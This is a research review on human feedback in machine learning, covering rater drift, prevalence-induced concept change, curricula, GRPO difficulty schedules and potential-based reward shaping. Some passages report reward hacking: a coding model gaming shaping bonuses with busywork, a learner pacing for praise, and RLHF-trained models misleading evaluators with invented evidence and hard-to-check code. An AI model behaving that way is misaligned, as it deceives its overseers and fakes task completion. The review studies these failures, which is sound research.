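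The same proof assumes that praise for correct actions continues forever. In Ho and colleagues' task, the praise stops when the dog enters the house. If later praise is discounted by 10% a step, four correct steps are worth 3.4, while stepping forward and back indefinitely is worth 5.3. E-COACH maximizes total feedback, so it could learn to step back and forth instead of entering the house. Feedback equal to the advantage would not cause this, because the advantage by definition averages zero over the learner's usual behavior. But people kept praising correct steps long after the dog had mastered them, and that extra praise could reward E-COACH for taking longer.

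### Correcting a learner without controlling it

A programmed expert can label the states a DAgger learner reaches as accurately as any other states. A person may label them less accurately, because people steer partly by feeling how the vehicle responds to their steering.

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, describe two forms of the problem. If the learner drives the whole time, the person turns a steering wheel that has no effect. If control passes back and forth, the car responds only to some of the person's movements, which feels like a delay. Drivers may then overcorrect or change how they drive, and the learner copies the change. Kelly and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Laskey and colleagues for the point that people need enough control to give good corrections. That study compared letting the robot or the human determine which states the training covers.

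In HG-DAgger, the learner drives until the human judges the situation unsafe. The human then takes over completely, steers back to safety, and returns control. Only the human's actions during these takeovers become training labels.

Kelly and colleagues compared this with DAgger and behavioral cloning on a road with parked cars. All three started from the same 10,000 labels and then received up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. With DAgger, the human made 85% of the decisions in the first round and about 44% in the fifth. In simulation, DAgger's learner became unstable in the later rounds, while HG-DAgger's kept improving. On a real car with simulated obstacles, the results were:

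| Method | Collisions | Times off the road | Distance from human steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 1 | 6 | 0.117 |
| DAgger | 1 | 1 | 0.106 |
| HG-DAgger | 0 | 0 | 0.083 |

The last column measures how much the learner's distribution of steering angles differs from the human's. Kelly and colleagues consider the test on the real car too small to be conclusive. They suspect that DAgger became unstable because the human's labels got worse, but they did not measure label quality. The methods also collected labels in different situations, which alone could explain the difference. A cleaner test would have the same driver handle the same situations with and without control of the car, and compare the steering.

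If Kelly and colleagues are right, the driver still knows how the car should move but can't express it accurately through a wheel that doesn't respond properly. That would be a different cause from a drifting standard.

One weakness of HG-DAgger is that it learns only from what the driver considers unsafe. A driver who gets used to the learner passing close to parked cars may stop intervening, and the learner then receives no corrections for it. HG-DAgger also estimates a safety threshold from how uncertain the learner was when the driver took over. It uses only the last quarter of the takeovers, because the learner is most like the finished one by then. If the driver had become more tolerant, the threshold would reflect that tolerance.

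### How trainers change during a session

Trainers give feedback differently, which complicates all of these results. Zhang and colleagues' survey of human guidance describes earlier findings that some trainers mainly reward correct actions, some mainly punish mistakes, and some give little feedback at all. Silence can mean approval or disapproval, depending on the trainer's instructions. When Georgiou, Wang and colleagues had 36 people score a robot during a card game, the scorers gave different amounts of partial credit for the same failures. In simulations, these differences affected the models trained on the scores. Averages over many trainers, like those for the virtual dog, may therefore describe few individual trainers accurately.

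Recent studies have found that trainers change their behavior during training, but these studies mostly measure effort and speed. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025), people taught a robot and received feedback on their teaching. One group's feedback was based on the robot's performance, and the other's also considered the teacher's intentions. After the first round of positive feedback, 47% of the performance group and 54% of the other group increased their teaching. By the fifth round, the shares were 27% and 29%. The shares may have fallen because the robot was doing well or because the teachers were tired.

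In *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), children taught a robot in two games. Their feedback was right 89% of the time in a game about parts of the body and 74% of the time in a grammar game. Their median time per round in the first game fell from 12.6 seconds in the first five rounds to 9.3 in the last five, but their time in the grammar game did not change significantly. These times do not show whether the children still accepted the same answers.

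*Teaching is a Process* (2026) argues that people often distort their natural signals to make up for the way a robot learns. For example, a trainer might exaggerate her praise because the robot barely reacts to a mild "good". Someone who sees only her ratings could then wrongly conclude that her standards had changed. To check whether they had, an experimenter could have trainers judge the same recorded actions before and after the session, when there is no learner to influence.

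## Experiments on whether human raters keep the same standard

Raters who grade finished outputs are easier to study than trainers who react to a learner's every step, because an experimenter can show them the same output twice. But a different grade the second time does not always mean a different standard. Suppose one of the publisher's raters scores summaries from 0 to 10, and her scores change over a month. There are at least four possible causes:

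| Cause | Example | Does it depend on the learner? |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | She gives the same summary a 6 on Monday and a 7 on Friday | No |
| A clearer idea of what she wants | A summary without dates makes her realize that dates matter | Partly, because the learner's outputs affect what she notices |
| Comparison with recent items | After fifty summaries of 200 words, one of 150 seems short | Yes |
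| Being misled | She gives a high score to an invented figure because the summary cites a source for it | Yes |

Noise in a rater's scores has no consistent direction, so it doesn't pull her toward the learner. If she gets a clearer idea of what she wants, her later scores may even reflect the intended target better. Comparison is the most likely route to a co-adapted compromise, and it may also explain why the people who trained the virtual dog gave policy-dependent feedback. If a rater is misled, her standard hasn't moved, because she still wants accurate summaries but can't see that the one she is rating is wrong.

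### Rating the same idea twice

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two surveys, a median of 23 days apart. Each survey contained six AI-generated ideas and one human idea, taken from a recent paper in the participant's field. The human idea was the same both times, and participants didn't know that any idea would be repeated. They scored each idea's overall quality from 0 to 10, along with eight narrower qualities such as originality and clarity.

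The repeated idea's average score rose by 0.44 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so the data are compatible with no change (P = 0.121). Individual scores moved in both directions, and the changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. With that much variation, a study would need about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of 0.44 points.

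The overall score had a reliability of 0.586, where 1 would mean that everyone repeated their first score exactly. Roughly 59% of the variation in scores therefore came from differences that lasted from one survey to the next. At that reliability, one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before we could be confident that the change was more than noise. Some of the narrower ratings were even less stable. Reliability was only 0.28 for clarity, though it was 0.60 for originality.

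Shan and Shao propose measuring drift as one minus the correlation between old and new scores. On this measure, people as inconsistent as these researchers could show a drift of about 0.4 without any change in their standards. Before using it on human raters, a developer would need to know how much they disagree with themselves when they haven't seen any new outputs in between.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could improve by learning from the first survey. They adjusted a language model to predict the participants' ratings, then had it choose each person's six AI ideas for the second survey from the same pool of 100 candidates. These ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first six. But after the researchers subtracted each person's change in rating for the repeated human idea, they scored 0.16 points lower, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45. On average,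 2.78 of the six ideas appeared in both surveys. Without these, the gain was 0.57 points before the correction and 0.12 after it. Neither corrected change was statistically significant.

The evidence is too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the gain was transient, because the interval includes a true gain of 0.45 points, which is more than the researchers saw before the correction. The correction is valid only if whatever raised the score of the repeated human idea raised the scores of new ideas equally. If people liked that idea better because they had read it before, the correction removed some real improvement. A second group that received ideas from the unadjusted system both times would have been a better comparison.

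The same data show little sign that participants' standards changed in other ways. The weight they gave to each of the eight qualities did not change significantly. The repeated idea's score also did not depend significantly on how good the ideas just before it were, which is evidence against a large comparison effect. But the study could easily have missed a small effect, because each person rated only one repeated idea.

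The study does show that one expert's rating on one day is a poor record of that expert's standard. A single score had a typical error of about 1.6 points, so the average of 100 independent scores would have an error of about 0.16. But averaging would not remove a shift that all the raters shared.

### Criteria that form during grading

In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine software practitioners using a tool called EvalGen to check how well a language model extracted named entities, such as companies, from tweets. EvalGen suggested criteria and wrote automatic tests for them while the practitioner marked outputs as good or bad. It then selected the tests that best matched those marks.

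The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also needed to grade outputs to discover their criteria. Shankar and colleagues call the resulting changes criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing ones. One practitioner said "I think it's hard to know until you see it" when unsure whether the model should be allowed to list a company that appeared only in a hashtag.

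Most of this looks like people working out what they want, but one example is harder to classify. Two practitioners started by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to accept those in which most of the entries were proper nouns. They may have realized that one stray word does little harm, or they may have lowered their standard to what the model could do. An experimenter could test this by giving a second group outputs from a model that rarely includes stray words. If that group kept the strict rule, the practitioners probably relaxed theirs because of the model's behavior.

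Grades alone can hide such changes. In another incident, a practitioner had come to think that an output was fine but twice marked it as bad, only to be consistent with earlier grades. A reward model trained on those grades would learn a standard that the practitioner no longer held.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria would keep changing even if people graded for longer, because people changed them in response to the particular outputs they saw. This is a reasonable argument, but they didn't test it. Their study was also too small to estimate how common criteria drift is, and no model learned from the grades.

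In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used such services to write evaluation criteria after reading only a request to a language model. The participants then read three responses and could refine their criteria or add new ones. Five language models did the same task.

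The study again found criteria drift. After reading the responses, all three sources wrote criteria about features present in them. This could be a first step toward a compromise, since people who grade what a response contains may overlook what is missing. But the instructions invited participants to revise, and no group wrote criteria a second time without seeing responses. Everyone also read the same three responses for each request, so the study can't show whether different responses would have led to different criteria.

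The experts had many of their standards before they saw any response. Dietitians set limits on added sugar and minimum amounts of fiber, and teachers listed the solution methods a hint should mention. If a developer saved such a list, it would be a fixed reference for the standards the experts could anticipate, and their later additions would show what they learned from the outputs.

### When a category becomes rare

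In the best-known experiments on comparison, people assigned categories instead of scores. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues showed students 1,000 colored dots, one at a time, and asked whether each was blue. The colors ranged from very purple to very blue. For one group, half of the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the other group, that share began at half but fell in steps to 6% after the first 200 dots.

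The first group judged each color the same way at the end as at the start. As blue dots became rare, the second group's category of "blue" widened to include some purple dots that they had earlier called not blue.

Levari and colleagues then tried to make the effect disappear:

- They told people in advance that blue dots would become less common.
- They told people to answer consistently, and offered some of them a chance at a $10 bonus for doing so.
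- They cut the share of blue dots suddenly instead of gradually.

The effect occurred every time. In the statistical model, it was smallest for people who could earn the bonus, so motivation may have reduced it somewhat. When blue dots became more common instead, people stopped calling some borderline dots blue.

The same thing happened with more complex judgments. When threatening faces became rare, 48 students judging computer-generated faces started to see more of the neutral ones as threatening. In the experiment closest to a rater's work, 84 students played members of a research ethics board and approved or rejected short proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, students rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

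Most of the dot experiments had between 20 and 40 participants, but each made hundreds of judgments, and the result recurred across five variations. The size of the shift in other settings is less certain. The students also could not tell whether their answers were right, which affected the results.

### Feedback can reverse the effect

Studies of baggage screening and medical images had long found the opposite. When weapons or tumors are rare, people call fewer ambiguous images positive and miss more real cases. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed that feedback could explain the difference. They repeated the dot experiment online. Each person judged some series of dots with a message after each answer saying whether it was correct, and other series without one. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%,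 people called more of the borderline dots blue without feedback, as before, but fewer with it.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who get no feedback notice that they have been answering "blue" less often, suspect that they have become too strict, and loosen up, while people who get feedback notice their errors. Suppose someone misjudges 20% of the blue dots and 20% of the others. If 50 out of 100 dots are blue, that person makes 10 errors of each kind. If only 10 are blue, the person wrongly calls 18 dots blue and misses 2 blue ones, so nearly all the corrections are for saying "blue" too often.

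Correct feedback did not keep people's standards fixed. When people received feedback and blue dots were rare, they even rejected some of the bluest dots more often. The effect could also outlast the feedback. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had started with feedback stayed strict after it stopped, and they did not widen their category when the target shape became rare.

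Later results agree more on what happens with feedback than on what happens without it:

| Study | Task | With feedback, when targets were rare | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) | Skin lesions | Stricter | Slightly looser, not significant |
| Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* | Abnormal blood cells | Stricter | No significant change |
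| Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* | Finding a T among Ls | More missed targets | More false alarms |

The blood cell study tested 25 novices and 21 people with experience of reading blood samples, mostly medical technologists. With feedback, the experienced group's standard still shifted, but less than the novices' did. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe point out that categories have widened most reliably when they have no exact boundary, as with "blue". This is more true of "helpful" or "well written" than of a factual error.

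A 2022 study of 419 women found that, as thin bodies became more common in a series of images of women, participants judged more of the ambiguous bodies to be overweight. In 2024, Clearer Thinking, an organization that repeats published psychology experiments, ran the study again with 201 women and found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant. Clearer Thinking doesn't consider this strong evidence against the original finding, because participants saw very few bodies in the range where judgments were most likely to change, and 201 participants were probably too few to make up for that.

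An AI judge's standard might not drift in the same direction as a person's. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change: Universal or Context-Dependent?* (2025) trained a standard sequence-learning model on categories whose frequencies changed over time. The model assigned ambiguous items to the category that had become common, while people without feedback assign them to the one that has become rare. If this is also true of larger models, a developer could not predict drift in people by studying an AI judge that continues to train.

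### What this could mean for raters of an improving model

Suppose raters flag a model's flawed answers. In an early batch of 100 answers, 50 are seriously flawed and 20 are borderline, and the raters flag all of the serious cases and 5 of the borderline ones. After training, a batch of the same size has only 10 serious cases but still has 20 borderline ones. By the original standard, the raters should flag 15 answers. If they now apply "flawed" more broadly and flag 15 of the borderline answers, they will flag 25 in total, and the model will seem to have improved less than it has.

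Training on these flags would push a learner past the original target. For example, once dangerous answers become rare, raters looking for dangerous advice might start flagging harmless remarks about medicine, and the model could become overcautious. The raters' standard would move away from the learner, whereas in a co-adapted compromise it moves toward the learner.

The experiment in which blue dots became more common suggests that raters may become too tolerant of a model's bad habit as it spreads. If training makes a model flatter users, for example, raters will see more flattery and may stop flagging mild cases. The model would then be corrected less often for flattery. The same tendency to shift standards could make raters too demanding of a model that is improving.

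A shifting standard is a greater risk when raters flag or score single answers than when they pick the better of two, as in most preference labeling. A rater comparing two answers doesn't need to decide where "flawed" begins, so a shift in that boundary has no effect as long as it applies to both answers.

All of this is extrapolation, because none of these experiments used outputs from a model in training or let people's judgments affect what they saw next. Simulated labelers can't fill this gap because their standard is fixed. An experiment with people could give one group answers from successive versions of a model and another group a mixture of answers that stays the same throughout. Both groups would grade the same stored answers before and after. If their grades on the stored answers diverged by more than noise could explain, the model's improvement would have changed the raters' standard.

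Developers might counteract such shifts by controlling what raters see. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of visual search studies, describes experiments that inserted short blocks with many targets and feedback into long stretches with few targets and no feedback. People became more willing to report a target, and remained so when targets were rare again. A developer could similarly add answers with known flaws to the raters' queue, but would need to choose the proportion carefully, because raters who get feedback while flaws are rare can learn to overlook them.

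### Errors that become harder to see

A rater whose standard stays the same can still teach a learner the wrong lesson. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) measured how often people accepted a model's wrong answers before and after RLHF. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each response. In the other, the model wrote programs, and 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to check each one.

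Training didn't use these evaluators' judgments. For the reading task, the reward came from a model trained either on people's judgments of similar arguments or on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programming task, the reward came from passing each program's two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks people had run in a pilot study.

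| Task and reward | Rise in answers that people approved | Wrong judgments, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

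The share of correct answers barely changed. The evaluators didn't know which version of the model produced each answer, and they worked about as hard on both. After training, the model supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Its wrong programs were harder to read but passed the few tests that evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, their wrong answers misled people far less often.

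The same group of people judged both versions, so a gradual change in their standards can't easily explain the difference. The answers themselves had changed, as they had with Zhou's frozen AI judge.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) later questioned how much of this was due to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found what they consider major bugs in the code, which made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one of the experiments, reran it, and found no evidence for the original claims. In a forum version of the critique, they add that they don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people.

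The reported bugs affected how the models were trained, so the measurements of people still have some value. They show that people can accept wrong answers from one version of a model much more often than from another, even when they try equally hard. But the measurements are no longer good evidence that a normal training run would produce such a model, or that the effect would be this large. The corrected experiment covered only one setting, so the question remains open for the others.

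## Curriculum and shaping studies

The publisher could make its learner's task easier at first through a curriculum or through shaping. In a curriculum, the tasks change but the right answer to each one stays the same. For example, the publisher could start with short articles and move on to long ones, asking for 100 words throughout. In shaping, the supervisor rewards a rough approximation and later stops rewarding it. The publisher could use articles of every length but accept 150 words for the first month and only 100 after that. Shaping carries more risk of residue because the learner has to give up something that used to earn a reward.

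In either case, the easier start might change the learner's final behavior or only how soon the learner reaches it. These two effects can easily be confused in experiments, because a learner that is only faster will still perform better if training stops early.

### Early experiments on the order of tasks

Bengio, Louradour and colleagues (2009), in *Curriculum Learning*, define a curriculum by how likely training is to use each example z:

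chance of using z ∝ W(z) × P(z).

P(z) is how common example z is in the final task, and W(z) is a weight between 0 and 1. Easy examples start with high weights. The weights never fall, and all reach 1 at the end, so the last stage is ordinary training on the final task.

Bengio and colleagues trained networks to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart, showing them only squares, circles and equilateral triangles at first, then the full variety. Across 20 random seeds, networks did best on new images when they spent half of the maximum training time on the easy shapes. Each run ended when its error on a separate set of images stopped improving, or at a time limit, so the curriculum seems to have led to a different end point and not just a faster start. The curriculum networks had also seen more images in total. To test whether this explained the gain, the researchers trained other networks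 on both sets mixed together, and those still did significantly worse.

A second experiment, on predicting the next word in Wikipedia text, is harder to interpret. The curriculum started with the 5,000 most common words and grew to 20,000. When training stopped, the average logarithm of the correct word's rank was 2.78 with the curriculum and 2.83 without it, which is roughly a rank of 16 instead of 17. The gap was still growing at that point, so it is unclear whether the model trained without a curriculum would have caught up.

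*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur, 2020) tested the idea on a much larger scale by training more than 25,000 image classifiers. Its main experiments combined 180 schedules for adding images with three orders (easy first, hard first and random) and ran each combination three times.

If 180 schedules all worked equally well, the best of their averages would still lie about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean by luck, so reporting only that one would show an apparent improvement. Wu and colleagues therefore ran ordinary training 540 times, divided the runs into 180 groups of three, and used the best group as the baseline. No order or schedule significantly beat it. Adding images in random order worked as well as adding the easy ones first.

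Easy-first training helped when runs were very short, about one or five passes through the data instead of a hundred. It also helped when 20 to 80% of the labels were scrambled. But with 20% or 60% scrambled, the best schedules never used the scrambled examples, so the gain in those cases came from leaving out wrong labels and is weak evidence that order matters.

### When order changes the end point

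Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe (2021), in *An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks*, analyze a model simple enough to solve exactly. A one-layer learner classifies examples in which only some features matter. In easy examples the irrelevant features barely vary, so the learner can more easily learn which ones to ignore.

If the learner sees each example once, starting with the easy ones speeds up learning but has little effect on final accuracy. If it trains on each set until it stops improving, order has no effect. This is because the loss is convex, as in the guarantees for converging supervisors, so it has a single lowest point, and the last set of examples determines where that point is.

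Order matters again if something ties the later solution to the earlier one. Saglietti and colleagues add a penalty for moving away from the weights learned in the first stage:

second-stage loss = ordinary loss + (k/2) × ‖new weights − first-stage weights‖².

Suppose a learner has one weight, w, and trains to convergence on easy examples with a loss of ½(w − 6)², then on hard examples with a loss of ½(w − 10)². Without a penalty for moving away from the weight it learned first, the learner ends at 10, whatever that weight was. If the second stage adds a penalty of ½k(w − 6)² with k = 1/3, the learner ends at (10 + 6/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 9. If the order is reversed and the penalty is centered on 10, it ends at 7.

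In the full model, this tie improved final accuracy when few of the features mattered. Easy-first training nearly always did best, followed by hard-first and then mixed training. When more than half of the features mattered, splitting the data into stages could worsen the result. The penalty doesn't depend on the quality of the first lesson, so it would also preserve a wrong one.

A deep network's training loss has many minima, so training order can affect which one the network reaches, even without a penalty. Bengio and colleagues seem to have seen this in their shape experiment. But Wu and colleagues also trained deep classifiers, and found that order made no difference after full-length training.

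People may be more sensitive to order. Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks*, asked 207 people to sort eight cartoon bugs into "good" and "bad". One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six bugs, and the other two were exceptions. Everyone had 240 practice trials with feedback and saw each bug equally often, but the exceptions came mostly late, evenly throughout, or mostly early. Rubruck and colleagues also trained a small network on each person's exact sequence. In a final test without feedback, the learners followed these strategies:

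| When the exceptions came | People using rule and exceptions | People using only the rule | Networks using rule and exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly late | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% |
| Evenly throughout | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| Mostly early | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% |

The correct answers were the same for everyone, yet the groups ended up with different strategies. Forgetting may explain part of the difference. The "mostly late" group had just finished a block in which half of the bugs were exceptions, while the "mostly early" group had just finished one with none. The experiment also stopped after 240 trials, and more practice might have eliminated the difference.

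### Preset orders for language models

Large language models respond to the order of training examples more like the image classifiers than like the people. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on arithmetic and logic puzzles, then tested them on harder puzzles than any in training. They varied the order of the training problems but kept the number of updates the same. On problems with 11 or more steps, one small model's accuracy rose from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with easy problems first. A larger model reached 87% with either order. No order had a consistent advantage across the models, tasks and training methods.

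*Understanding Curriculum Learning in Large Language Models via Cross-Difficulty Optimization Dynamics* (2026) reports that easy-first training scored highest on Sudoku (0.205 against 0.164 for random order) but lowest on programming (0.580 against 0.607).

The order of training examples may affect the course of training more than the peak performance a model reaches. Elgaar and Amiri found in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) that models went through the same phases regardless of order, but order changed how long they spent in each phase. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), random order usually reached about the same peak as the curriculum but was less reliable. In one random-order run, all 15 designs from the seventh pass through the data failed.

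### Difficulty that follows the model's success rate

A preset order can't respond if a model learns faster or slower than planned. Many developers therefore choose problems by the model's current success rate. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, the model writes several answers to each problem and learns from those that score above or below the group's average. If every answer is right or every answer is wrong, there is nothing to learn. With four answers and a success rate of p, the chance of a mixed group is

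1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴.

This is 88% when p is 0.5 but only 19% when p is 0.05 or 0.95.

In theory, suitable stages should speed up learning. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and an untrained model gets each one right half the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 1,024 attempts. If training adds one step at a time, and one success is enough to learn a step, the model needs only about 20 attempts. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves, for the setting it analyzes, that a curriculum saves attempts only if its stages together are no harder than the final task. When attempts are limited, such a difference in speed can determine the result. A model that gets only 500 attempts at the full problem has a 61% chance of never solving it, and then has no success to learn from.

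Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, used a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model has to combine two to five numbers to reach a target. Every 100 steps, their program tested a 3-billion-parameter model on separate puzzles of each size. It moved on to harder puzzles sooner if the model was ahead of schedule, and it brought back more variety if the model was forgetting easier ones. The rule for a correct answer never changed. All runs used the same number of training answers:

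| Training | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 43.2% | 47.0% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 26.4% |
| Preset easy-to-hard schedule | 44.5% | 41.9% | 19.2% | 34.3% | 35.0% |
| Schedule that follows the model | 45.8% | 58.9% | 25.1% | 39.9% | 42.4% |

The adaptive schedule beat each alternative in all four runs, but its 16-point average lead over ordinary training comes largely from the two runs in which ordinary training collapsed. In the other two, the average lead was about 7 points. With its extra testing, the adaptive run took 12.9 hours in one set of timings, while the ordinary run took 10.8, so the two methods used the same number of training answers but not the same total computation. Pant and colleagues also used the first run's seed to set up their method, and they consider four runs too few to establish statistical significance.

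Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, found a much smaller effect on grade-school math. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote eight answers to each problem, and the program trained only on problems within a chosen range of success. The staged version began with problems the model usually solved and then moved to harder ranges. These are averages over three runs:

| Training | Accuracy on new problems |
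|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 64.4% |
| Preset easy-to-hard order | 65.2% |
| Always 3 to 5 right out of 8 | 64.5% |
| Staged, up to 2 to 4 right out of 8 | 65.9% |
| Staged, then on to 1 to 3 right out of 8 | 64.1% |

The success rates changed a great deal. Only 21% of the tracked problems that started an ordinary run in the middle range were still there at the end. Yet the preset order, which ignored these changes, came within 0.7 points (about nine test problems) of the best adaptive result.

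Li and colleagues report the highest test accuracy that each of the first three methods reached at any point, which slightly favors those methods. But the staged schedule was supposed to continue into the last range, where its advantage disappeared. A developer could have noticed the decline without the test set, because accuracy on separate practice problems fell too. The runs also differed in length, so this experiment does not show what would happen with equal computation.

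Other studies report gains mainly in speed. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2025) reported in *SPEED-RL* that training ran two to six times as fast without losing accuracy, but in September 2025 they added a notice that they were investigating a problem that could change the results. *Actor-Curator* (2026) reports scores at least as high as those from random selection, in fewer steps. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) report in *DARE* that choosing problems by difficulty does little for final performance unless the training itself also changes.

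To separate speed from the end point, researchers can fit a curve to the whole run. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives this one, in which C is the computation used so far:

score = start + (ceiling − start) / [1 + (C_mid / C)^B].

C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose two methods start at 0.20, with B at 1. The first has a ceiling of 0.60 and makes half of its gain in 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.65 but takes 4,000 hours to make half of its gain. After 1,000 hours the first method leads by 0.40 to 0.29, but after 100,000 hours the second leads by 0.63 to 0.60.

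*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) used such curves and found that permanently dropping problems the model solved at least 90% of the time raised the estimated ceiling. This is better evidence of a changed end point than a comparison after a few hundred steps, although the ceiling is an extrapolation. A program checks the answers in all of these experiments, so a higher ceiling means the model comes closer to the intended target.

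### Choosing examples and help to suit the learner

Machine teaching takes this kind of adaptation further. The teacher already knows the solution and looks for the examples that will teach it to the learner fastest. In Liu, Dai and colleagues' *Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), the teacher chooses each example based on the learner's current progress.

If the teacher can read the learner's weights w, and the target weights are w\*, it can calculate what each example would do. A training step of size η along the gradient g changes the squared distance to the target by

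η²‖g‖² − 2η × (w − w\*)·g.

The best next example is the one that makes this number most negative. Suppose the target weights are 10 and 10, and the learner is at 4 and 9. An example that depends mainly on the first weight will usually help more. Once that weight reaches 9.5, an example that depends mainly on the second becomes more useful. The choice of examples depends on the learner's current weights, while w\* and the correct answers derived from it stay fixed. Liu and colleagues prove that teachers who choose examples this way can reduce the number needed.

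*Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning* (2021) changes the learner as well. An ordinary learner treats each example as random, while a teacher-aware learner also uses the fact that the teacher selected it. In the two-weight case, an example about the first weight suggests that the second needs less correction, since otherwise the teacher would probably have chosen differently. The paper proves under mild assumptions that this learner improves faster than an ordinary one, and confirms it in experiments with programmed and human teachers. The benefit depends on the learner having the right model of its teacher. If the examples were random, the learner would still treat them as deliberate choices and draw unwarranted conclusions.

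Human teachers can't directly inspect what a pupil has learned, so they have to ask questions. In 2015, Janneke van de Pol and colleagues published a classroom trial with 30 social studies teachers and 768 pupils aged 12 to 15. All the teachers taught the same five-lesson project on the European Union, with pupils working in small groups. Some also received training in finding out what pupils understood and adapting their help to it.

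Closely fitted help led to higher achievement when groups worked alone for longer, after the researchers adjusted for pupils' effort. When teachers helped a group often, pupils learned more from help that was less closely fitted. One possible reason is that teachers have to question pupils before fitting the help, and frequent questioning interrupts their work. Teachers whose help fitted well may also have differed in other ways. All pupils studied the same subject matter, so teachers were again adapting the help and not the standard.

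### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

The dogs that paced along the path collecting praise show how shaping can fail. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how promising the state is. When the learner moves from s to s′, it receives the bonus

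F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the factor by which it discounts each later reward. To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses along any route s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels, as does every later term. Only −Φ(s₀) remains if the final state has a potential of zero. If the task never ends, the term for the latest state shrinks to zero because of the discount. The starting state doesn't depend on what the learner does next, so the bonus changes the value of every policy by the same amount and doesn't affect which policy is best.

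The dog's path has a start, three squares and a house worth 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. As before, if a trainer gives a bonus of 0.5 for each forward step onto a square and none for stepping back or entering the house, pacing is worth more than going home. If the bonuses instead come from potentials of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 on the three squares and zero at the start and the house, the first step forward earns 0.45. Stepping back earns −0.50, which is worth −0.45 after one step's discount, so the two cancel. The bonuses on the way home are 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and −1.50, which also add up to zero after discounting.

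| Behavior | House reward only | Plus 0.5 per forward step onto a square | Plus potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go straight home | 0.73 | 2.1 | 0.73 |
| Step forward and back forever | 0 | 2.6 | 0 |

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without further knowledge of the task, any bonus of a different form might make a worse policy look best.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes such a failure in a language model trained to fix software bugs. The model almost never fixed one, so its attempts scored zero and it had nothing to learn from. The developers added points for editing a file, running the tests and producing a change. This kept training going, but the model learned to do these things without fixing the bugs. A potential-based bonus would not have rewarded this busywork, but it could not have guaranteed that the model learned to fix bugs, because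 the theorem covers which policy is best and not whether training will find it.

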